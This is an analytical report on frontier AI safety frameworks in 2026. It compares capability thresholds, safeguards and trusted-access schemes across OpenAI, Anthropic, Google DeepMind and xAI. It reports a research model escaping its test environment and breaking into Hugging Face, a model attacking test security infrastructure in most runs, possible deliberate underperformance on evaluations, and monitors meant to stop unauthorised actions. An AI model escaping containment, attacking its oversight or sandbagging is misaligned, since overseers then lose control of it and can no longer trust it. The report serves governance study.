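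For misuse, OpenAI's framework gives examples of claims the company might make and the evidence that could support them. The company might show that malicious users cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model, that monitoring would catch them before they did too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. Each claim describes an outcome, and an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the evidence for it is good enough. For securing the model's weights, the framework is closer to a list of measures, with headings such as access management and secure software development.

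An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the new version clearer than the old one about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because two people could agree on every fact about a filter and still disagree about whether it "sufficiently" minimises the risk.

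The 2025 text specifies even less for Critical models. It sets no safeguards or security standard for them, and requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has set one. That gap became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had Critical cyber abilities. The company responded with containment measures such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

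OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then confirmed the rating and described the safeguards a model at this level needs. They must robustly prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, or from carrying out complete attacks on well-protected targets. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes without authorisation. To counter misuse, OpenAI combined trained refusals with classifiers and later investigation of suspicious use. It also applied stricter limits to accounts it judged risky and initially restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers. It added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop a task to guard against unauthorised actions.

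These requirements are much more specific than "sufficiently minimize", but they still set no numerical targets. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not give a rate that Astra had to reach. The figure also counts only the model's own refusals, not what the classifiers and investigators would have caught. OpenAI announced Astra's broad release two days later in its *Safety overview* (2026).

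### The OpenAI framework now in force

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, still appears to be the current one. In May 2026, OpenAI called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal purposes. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Unlike the newer document, the Preparedness Framework does not depend on how much computing power went into a model.

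On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards across training and deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thought the framework's text, mostly written in 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI still used the existing Critical threshold to classify Astra. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

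OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how the company currently organises safeguards by the stage a model has reached, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). While researchers train and test a model, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use it for ordinary work, and later when customers do, the company relies more on the model's alignment and on classifiers. After public release it also investigates suspicious accounts. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

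Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, safeguards during development become mandatory when a model reaches Critical, so a mistaken rating could leave a dangerous model unguarded. A late or mistaken rating does less harm if OpenAI isolates and monitors every frontier model during training, as the November document describes. The thresholds still help determine how strong the safeguards must be.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

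Google DeepMind's equivalent of a capability threshold is the critical capability level (CCL), the level of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures against it. The company sets these levels by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm in a given field and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. This description follows version 3.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), not the later version 3.1.

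A model reaches the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The CCL for cyberattacks is similar, but it covers help with high-impact attacks and does not specify the attackers' resources. Expected harm depends on what the model can do, how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, so a test of the model's knowledge cannot show by itself that it has reached either level. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for known weapons are easier to measure with a test because they describe how much the model helps a person with a given level of skill.

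The first version of the framework, in 2024, had one scale for the security of the model weights and another for deployment measures. The lowest deployment level required ordinary safety training. The second required standard industry safeguards aimed at the specific dangerous capability. The third required the developer to set a target for how robust its safeguards must be and show that they met it before release. The highest required high confidence that nobody could access the capability.

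Google DeepMind later dropped the deployment scale and kept the security scale. For both weapons and cyberattacks, version 3.0 recommends security roughly at RAND's level 2, which should stop most professional but opportunistic thieves. For deployment, it requires staff to develop and test safeguards, then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. A governance body within the company must approve the safety case before general release, and staff revise it afterwards if new evidence warrants it. The company is no longer limited to a fixed set of deployment safeguard levels, so readers can't look up which level a given ability requires.

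### The thresholds and safeguards side by side

The tables below compare the three frameworks on biological weapons and cyberattacks. "None" means that the framework has no entry of that kind.

**Biological weapons**

| Company and level | Threshold | Deployment safeguard | Containment | List or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | ASL-3 classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, continued search for jailbreaks | ASL-3 security; industry should guard against opportunistic theft | List for the company, outcome for the industry |
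| Anthropic, novel weapons | Model can replace scarce world-leading experts | ASL-3 or stronger, applied to more uses | ASL-3 or stronger; about SL4 recommended for the industry | List for the company, outcome for the industry |
| OpenAI, High | Meaningful help to novices creating known threats | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise misuse risk before release | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard | Outcome for deployment, mostly a list for security |
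| OpenAI, Critical | Help for experts creating new threats, or the whole process without people | None specified; development must halt until OpenAI sets a standard | None specified; same rule | None |
| Google DeepMind, CCL | Help to attackers with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | Measures backed by an approved safety case | About SL2 | Outcome for deployment, security level for containment |

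**Cyberattacks**

| Company and level | Threshold | Deployment safeguard | Containment | List or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | None | None | None |
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise misuse risk before release | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard; safeguards against misaligned actions before large-scale internal use | Outcome for deployment, mostly a list for security |
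| OpenAI, Critical | Zero-day exploits across many well-protected systems, or new attacks from a general goal | None specified in the framework; for Astra, robust prevention of misuse and fast detection of unauthorised actions | None specified in the framework; for Astra, isolation, network limits and weight protection | Outcome, set for Astra in 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, CCL | Help with high-impact attacks that adds severe expected harm | Measures backed by an approved safety case | About SL2 | Outcome for deployment, security level for containment |

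Anthropic's empty cells are dangers it chose not to cover in its policy. OpenAI's are empty because it put off defining a standard until a model needed one, which happened in cybersecurity in 2026. OpenAI's gaps are less worrying on paper, because its framework requires development to stop until the standard is defined. But OpenAI therefore settled its standard for Critical cyber models while a finished model was waiting for release. Campos and colleagues wanted to avoid that commercial pressure by setting standards before training.

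Several of the containment cells refer to a RAND security level, but none of the deployment cells contains a number. A reader can look up what kind of thief SL2 should stop and compare Google DeepMind's requirement with Anthropic's recommendation for known weapons. The two are close, since both are aimed at opportunistic theft. There is no similar way to compare OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" with a Google DeepMind safety case, because deployment safeguards have no public scale. A common rating system for jailbreaks, which OpenAI was working on with other companies in September 2026, might provide part of one.

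Frameworks sometimes describe containment less precisely than deployment safeguards. Anthropic's plan for known weapons, for example, covers filters in more detail than security. When a developer names a RAND security level, someone still has to check that the developer meets it.

The frameworks also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps an attacker. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, compares it with the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date is useful because, if developers compared each new model with whatever was already available, every release would seem to add only a little, even as the total help grew greatly.

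### xAI's limit on answered requests

xAI built its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 differently. To limit malicious use, the company set a condition for deployment that its model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. In the terms of this subject, xAI fixed a threshold for the safeguard (a KCI) and applied it whatever the model's score on tests of dangerous ability. The limit covers requests for help with weapons of mass destruction and with cyberattacks. For containment, xAI aimed to prevent a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models.

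Outsiders who know the test can check a numerical target of this kind by repeating the test, and a company that misses the target cannot easily claim to have met it. The company can also apply filters without waiting for a decision on whether the model has crossed a capability threshold.

The drawback is that the limit stays the same as models become more dangerous. If refusing 95% of queries also stopped 95% of attempts, the risk in the worked example would stay within tolerance as long as the model added no more than 0.004 to each attempt's chance of success. A model that added 0.01 would create 2.5 times the tolerated risk and still pass xAI's test. The assumption that refusals stop the same share of attempts is also probably too generous. If each query had an independent one-in-twenty chance of getting an answer, someone who tried twenty times would have a 64% chance of getting at least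 one. Real queries are not independent, but a determined attacker learns from each refusal, which may make the chance even higher. The measured refusal rate also depends heavily on whether the test includes skilled jailbreaks or only plain requests.

### How the 2025 frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues' December 2025 study gives a rough measure of how complete these documents were. It scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A hypothetical framework combining the best practice that any company had adopted on each criterion scored 54%.

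The composite score is the most useful of these figures because it shows that even the top-scoring company could have gained twenty percentage points by copying measures its competitors had already written down. This would require no new science, although some practices might not suit every company. The other 46 points are for things that none of the twelve companies did fully. Some of those may be very hard, such as justifying a numerical risk tolerance when estimates of the risk differ by a factor of ten or more.

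SaferAI based the criteria on its own method, so a low score shows that a framework is far from SaferAI's idea of good risk management. Someone who thought numerical thresholds gave a false sense of precision would weight the criteria differently. That would probably change the ranking more than the general finding, because most of the frameworks were also brief on matters that few people dispute, such as how a company will look for unforeseen risks.

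Anthropic's reason for abandoning fixed lists also applies to the scoring. If the right safeguards for a future model can't be known in advance, a framework that lists them in detail could earn credit for being specific and still be wrong. This is an argument against specifying controls in advance, but a much weaker one against specifying results. A company could let its engineers choose any filter and still commit to a maximum number of successful jailbreaks a month, or a minimum time that a skilled red team must need to break through. Anthropic's table specifies which attackers the safeguards must stop, but not how often the safeguards may fail, which a standard based on results would also need.

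The scores apply to the frameworks as written in 2025. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that the researchers assessed, while OpenAI's apparently remains in force. Stelling and colleagues also caution that they scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. OpenAI's practice in 2026 shows that the difference can be large. Before July, the company did not monitor all training and testing with tools. That month, one of its research models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. By August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, which took roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The company had not revised its framework since April 2025.

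## Deciding that a threshold has been crossed

If-then commitments are vulnerable to misjudgements like the one that preceded the Hugging Face break-in, because a developer that underestimates a model won't apply the safeguards it promised.

### Evidence about what a model can do

Task benchmarks are the easiest evidence to gather. They are fixed sets of problems that a computer can usually grade, so a developer can run them on each new model within days and compare the scores with the previous model's. However, the answers may have been in the model's training data, and once models score near the maximum, a benchmark cannot measure further improvement. Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability had reached that ceiling by August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

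Expert red-teamers can follow up whatever looks promising and may notice an ability that nobody wrote a test for. Their findings depend on who they are and how long they spend, so it is hard to compare two models. Uplift trials, such as Active Site's study of 153 novices, come closest to measuring how much a model would help an attacker, but they take months. Forecasting is the only one of these methods that can cover models nobody has built yet.

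Evaluators try to draw out everything a model can do, a process called elicitation. A model's refusal to do a dangerous task shows little about whether it could do it, and an attacker might get round the refusal with a jailbreak or a stolen copy of the weights. Evaluators therefore often test versions that refuse less, give them suitable tools and let them try many times. For example, OpenAI's published cyber scores for Astra come from the version available through Daybreak Blue, its access scheme for defensive security work. Even then, a model that fails a task may still have the ability, because the evaluators may have used poor prompts or tools.

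A model might also fail a test on purpose. Evaluators can look for signs of this in its written reasoning, but InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that this reasoning has become substantially less useful for monitoring the model.

Developers also allow for the time between tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The company aimed to set a warning level that a model would reach about a sixfold increase in effective compute before becoming dangerous. A model just below the warning level could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still be short of the dangerous level. Anthropic also planned to retest every three months, because better tools and fine-tuning can make an existing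 model more capable. A model that crosses the warning level may not be dangerous yet, so some models get safeguards before they need them.

### The precautionary activation of ASL-3

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 under ASL-2 because it judged the model well below the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the model had improved on some proxy tasks, which stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, and Anthropic expected the model's successors to approach or cross the threshold soon. It therefore decided to give its next top model the ASL-3 protections even if it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted to have the protections ready before they became mandatory, and to start learning how to improve them.

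That model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. It did clearly better than its predecessor on tests of dangerous biological ability, including tasks about acquiring a virus, and some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic said it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, but did not claim that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It said it might return the model to ASL-2 if further evaluation showed the baseline protections were enough. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less, under ASL-2.

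Read literally, a capability threshold requires safeguards once someone has shown that a model has the dangerous ability. Anthropic reversed this burden of proof for Opus 4, applying safeguards because it could not show that the model lacked the ability.

In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which it is hard to show that a model's risk is either low or high. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results didn't establish that the risk was high either, because a model can answer hard questions about virology and still be of little use to a beginner whose cell cultures keep dying.

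Anthropic had supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do physical laboratory work, but its results were ambiguous too. One reason Anthropic gave is that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a year-long study would describe models more than three doublings out of date. The paper's tasks mostly involve software, however, and models may improve more slowly at biology.

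The Active Site trial also had too few successes to measure the effect of language models precisely. Only about five people without models and four with them completed all the core tasks. If ten people with models had finished, twice as many as without, the difference would still not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on the full set of tasks, but it can't exclude a doubling, which might matter a lot if many people made the attempt. A larger trial or easier tasks would give a more precise answer, though easier tasks would be less like building a weapon.

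Anthropic protected its own model even though it could not say definitively that the threshold had been crossed. It had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, but it now concedes that this uncertainty weakened its argument to them.

### OpenAI's designation of Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It said it had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on experts' assessments. On 18 August, OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary. On 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to get that rating.

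OpenAI published several results in support. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working exploits for known software flaws. Because Astra's training data might have included descriptions of those flaws, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The company labels this test "June–August 2026". Astra ran code of its choice on the target much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did, while generating far less text. During the test, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers.

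OpenAI also ran expert-led assessments of Astra against a browser and an operating system with strong defences. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. Opening a single HTML file let the browser attack escape the sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer, and run commands on the machine. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

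These results are strong evidence of a rare ability, because browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software in everyday use. But they don't fully match the threshold's wording. The condition on zero-days requires exploits in "many" systems without human help, and OpenAI does not report how many systems it tried, how often Astra failed or how much the experts guided it. The alternative condition concerns new kinds of attack, and OpenAI describes no test of a complete attack on an organisation.

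OpenAI gives no score at which a model becomes Critical, and says that it based its conclusion on all the evidence together. That seems reasonable here, because a more literal demonstration would have required the company to produce working attacks on many more important systems, at some risk and with little effect on the decision. But a company relying on judgement could also wrongly leave a model at High, and outsiders would have trouble showing that it had.

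The rating depends on what Astra can do, regardless of what it tends to do. OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the security infrastructure around a test instead of solving the task, as in the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about Astra's behaviour, but it could not lower the rating, because a malicious user can give a well-behaved model a harmful goal.

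### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's research threshold is unusual because the company can cross it without any single model doing so. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic meets the threshold when it can "observe or expect" a doubling of progress, even if no model could yet replace its researchers. One year must bring as much improvement as two would at the baseline pace. The baseline takes into account both the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it achieved without such help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further.

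Doubling the rate of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model to explain why. The model assumes that half of improvement comes from more computing power and half from better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the rate of discovery varies with the square root of each, tripling that rate takes nine times (3²) as much labour.

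Cotra gives a range of four to nine times under such assumptions. She suggests the true figure may now be about ten, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. By these rough estimates, a company whose staff had become only twice as productive would be far from the threshold.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up research but had not doubled its pace. The company was less definite in a private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was a speed-up of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two times.

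METR had access to the private version of Anthropic's risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls an early-warning threshold. It calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures and thought that the public version understated the acceleration. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations nevertheless leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

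The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any such measurement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval around that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3, so Anthropic could be well short of the threshold or well past it. The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised one estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

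Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, read it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Readers can't determine from the published evidence whether Cotra is right, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not settle the question either.

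In filings for a planned sale of shares, Anthropic said in early November 2026 that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on 10 November that it had met it. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it does not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it calls this assessment uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since the card assesses one model and the filing assesses the direction of the company's research.

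There is a good argument for letting expected progress count towards a threshold, because by the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind those scores is already over. Anthropic admitted in its 2 November filing that it had recognised a past acceleration only afterwards. A forecast can provide the same kind of margin as a low pass mark on a test.

However, forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. METR could at least recalculate a figure from Anthropic's data, but Anthropic prevented it from disclosing some material, including the company's forecasts for future models. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't say which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic's declaration was cautious in this case, but a company that wanted to delay the same declaration could do so by not disclosing its expectations.

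### Warning signs from outside the laboratory

A model's test scores don't show how many people are trying to misuse it or what tools they have. In the worked example, if the number of serious attempts rose from 50 to 100 a year, safeguards would have to stop 95% of them, up from 90%, even though the model hadn't changed. Campos and colleagues therefore count real-world signs among their key risk indicators.

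In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported such a sign in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs an AI model through an attack and was originally written to test defences. They combined it with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. Artex, the most prominent of the six frameworks the NCSC named, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

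The weaknesses the attackers exploited were not new, and the agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks helped attackers by searching exhaustively, working fast and costing little. A model can therefore become more dangerous after release, as other people build better software around it. A test of whether a model can find unknown flaws would miss this kind of help. OpenAI's High threshold, which covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, is closer to what the NCSC observed.

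None of the Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI thresholds compared earlier uses a count of outside incidents as a trigger. Google DeepMind's critical capability levels could more easily take such a count into account, because they refer to expected harm, which rises with the number of attacks. But the company does not specify how large a rise would require it to act. The European code of practice comes closer to using incidents as a trigger, since it treats a serious incident involving a model, or a similar model, as grounds for updating the model's risk report.

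Companies do use outside evidence in less formal ways. In 2025, Anthropic said that expert advice and monitoring of traffic on its platforms would help it judge such things as the number of potential attackers. It also worked with firms that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in response to the Hugging Face break-in rather than to a test score.

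An automatic trigger would be hard to design because national incident counts rarely show whose model the attackers used. According to the NCSC, some attackers used open models, which no company can control once people have downloaded the weights. A rise in attacks with such models shouldn't by itself oblige OpenAI to restrict Astra. Misuse found in a developer's own logs is much easier to attribute, but the logs reveal only the misuse that monitoring catches, so a company with poor monitoring would look safest.

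Incident counts also arrive late. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that discoveries of new flaws had surged, but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a rise in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September. A threshold based on incident counts would have taken effect about two months after the attacks began to increase. For a biological weapon, the first recorded incident could itself be catastrophic.

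Outside signals would therefore work better as a reason to test again than as a replacement for capability thresholds. A framework could require a developer to retest its released models within a month of a public warning like the NCSC's, using the tools that attackers had adopted. This rule would apply even if people disagreed about whose model caused the rise.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

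How much evidence a developer should wait for depends on what the safeguards cost. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, H the harm that safeguards would prevent in a year if it has, and R the yearly cost of the safeguards, including the legitimate work they block. Acting early is worthwhile if

p × H > R, or p > R / H.

If, hypothetically, H is $1 billion and R is $20 million, a 2% chance that the model has crossed the threshold is enough to justify the safeguards. If they cost $300 million a year, the chance must be at least 30%. "We cannot rule it out" is therefore a good reason for cheap precautions and a much weaker one for expensive ones. A developer can hardly ever rule anything out, so the phrase would be more useful with a probability attached.

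Anthropic's precaution in 2025 had fairly small drawbacks. Its new filters blocked a narrow class of information, initially only about biological weapons, and early tests suggested that they would need only moderate extra computing power. The company could also have removed them if further evaluation had shown that Opus 4 didn't need them. Given the harm a biological attack could do, acting on a small probability was reasonable.

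With Astra, the restrictions were more likely to get in the way of useful work. OpenAI expected them to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and warned that they might interrupt legitimate tasks, including defensive security work and some tasks with no direct connection to security. People who find and repair software flaws need many of the same abilities as attackers, so restricting them needlessly can leave systems less safe. That harm is greater when attackers already have cheap open models. But Astra could do things that the attacks described by the NCSC did not require, such as finding new flaws in hardened software, and OpenAI had much more direct evidence of these abilities than Anthropic had of Opus 4's usefulness to a novice.

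Acting early also removes much of the pressure to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. Once the safeguards are running, a long and costly trial may not change what the developer does. This is tolerable while the safeguards are cheap, but the developer may lack the evidence it needs when deciding whether a more capable model requires much more expensive ones.

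## Restricting who may use a model

Strict safeguards do less harm to legitimate work if a developer applies them only to users it has not vetted. Under a trusted access scheme, vetted users get abilities that the developer blocks for everyone else. For example, a security engineer at a vetted employer can ask for a working exploit, while the same request from an unknown account gets a refusal. Duan, Kara and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, count access control and monitoring as the two safeguards that developers apply at deployment rather than to the model itself.

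### From no release to general release

A developer can keep a model to itself, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026, or offer it to a few partners that it chooses and negotiates with individually. It can also accept applications from professionals it doesn't know, which requires a procedure for vetting them. Ordinary paying customers need only an account and a means of payment, which give the developer some information about who they are but little about what they intend to do with the model. Users of a free service open to anyone provide even less information.

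Staged release means widening access step by step, as safeguards improve or as the developer learns from its first users. A developer can also offer two versions of the same model at once, a heavily filtered one for the public and a less filtered one for approved users.

An identity check discourages people who fear being traced and helps the developer recognise someone it has already banned. Proof of purpose, such as a description of the systems a team defends, shows whether the applicant has a plausible need. Contract terms forbid things the developer can't easily prevent, such as lending out a login. Regional limits exclude customers in countries the developer doesn't support. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its limits to any company more than half owned by companies from unsupported countries such as China, wherever it operates, because some companies from those countries had been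 getting access through foreign subsidiaries.

The developer can also revoke a customer's access, but that only stops further use of the model. A customer who has already obtained a working exploit can still use it.

### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release widely. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards, to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 used the same base model without some of the restrictions, and Anthropic at first reserved it for a small group of partners.

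Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, keeps this arrangement but takes applications for Mythos, which previously went to chosen partners. Organisations can apply if they are pursuing "beneficial applications in cybersecurity or biomedical research". Anthropic vets security teams through its Cyber Verification Program and biomedical researchers through its Life Sciences Verification Program, both of which it had recently expanded.

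Fable 5.2 is available to subscribers on Anthropic's Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans, and to developers through the API. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, when safeguards flag a query in most Claude applications, a weaker model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology). API customers have to set up this fallback themselves. With the fallback, a student whose harmless question about cells sets off the filter gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. But an attacker's flagged question can also reach the weaker model, so the method is only as safe as that model.

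The safeguards seem to make little difference to most scientific work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The safeguards could still seriously hinder virologists, whose questions look dangerous much more often, without changing the average much. Anthropic had already revised the biology safeguards on Fable 5 to reduce false alarms substantially.

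The Cyber Verification Program covers Mythos and also gives approved teams advanced cyber abilities on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, the models below Fable in Anthropic's range. One apparent reason for including them is that, in Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7% for the earlier Mythos 5.1. Restrictions have to be based on a model's abilities, because restricting only models with "Mythos" in the name would soon have left equally dangerous abilities open to everyone.

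As a condition of using Fable, Anthropic also keeps prompts and answers for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. It plans to let companies keep this data on their own infrastructure, where automated monitoring would check it. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no data retention. This protects their confidential work but leaves Anthropic with less data to investigate if one of their accounts misuses the model.

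### What Astra's rating changed for ordinary users

OpenAI started its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. When it released Astra in September, it limited the most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers.

For everyone else, the main change was more interruptions. If the monitor that looks for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before continuing. A task running through the API stops. Interruptions matter most for long, unattended jobs, since a false alarm at midnight can halt work until morning. Because OpenAI sets stricter limits for accounts it judges risky, two people with the same subscription can get different answers to the same question.

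### The Daybreak tiers and GPT-6 Cyber

Daybreak has two tiers. Blue is for everyday defence, such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. Red is for work that closely resembles an attack, such as writing exploits to test whether a flaw is real. The table lists the rules from OpenAI's help page.

| Access | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | General models with standard safeguards; no specialised cyber models |
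| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations; a few individuals by exception | Fewer refusals on newer models too, including Astra; access to GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a separate approval | OpenAI's most capable cyber model |

Blue differs much more from Red than from ordinary access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often models carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, used through Red, completed 95%. Blue removed the separate filters around Sol, but Sol itself had also learned to refuse such requests, so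 OpenAI had to train a different model to carry them out.

Blue also gives less access to frontier models than it used to. In September, OpenAI said that wider defensive access to Astra would come through Blue. In November, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the company was extending early tests of this kind to more organisations and individual researchers. But under the help page's general rule, Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue unless the customer's organisation also has Red approval. That exception does not apply to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, for which users need Red itself.

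OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of Red customers on 5 November 2026 and planned to extend it to all Red customers over the following weeks. Shao reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of those flaws, 588 were new. The Linux exploits could give someone with an ordinary account on a machine full control of it.

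OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how a company gets access. An administrator submits a form, and OpenAI may ask about the company's security work and how it plans to use the model. Persona, an identity-verification firm, then checks the company's identity through a "Know Your Business" check. OpenAI separately assesses whether the applicant is suitable, based on factors that include the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could do to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

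An approval specifies the models, users and workspace or project it covers. Access is off until the company's administrator turns it on for particular staff or projects, and users generally have to turn it on for their requests as well. Red also requires single sign-on, which makes employees log in through their company's own identity system. By default, the GPT-6 Cyber API accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list.

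Customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not build Daybreak into products for their own customers.
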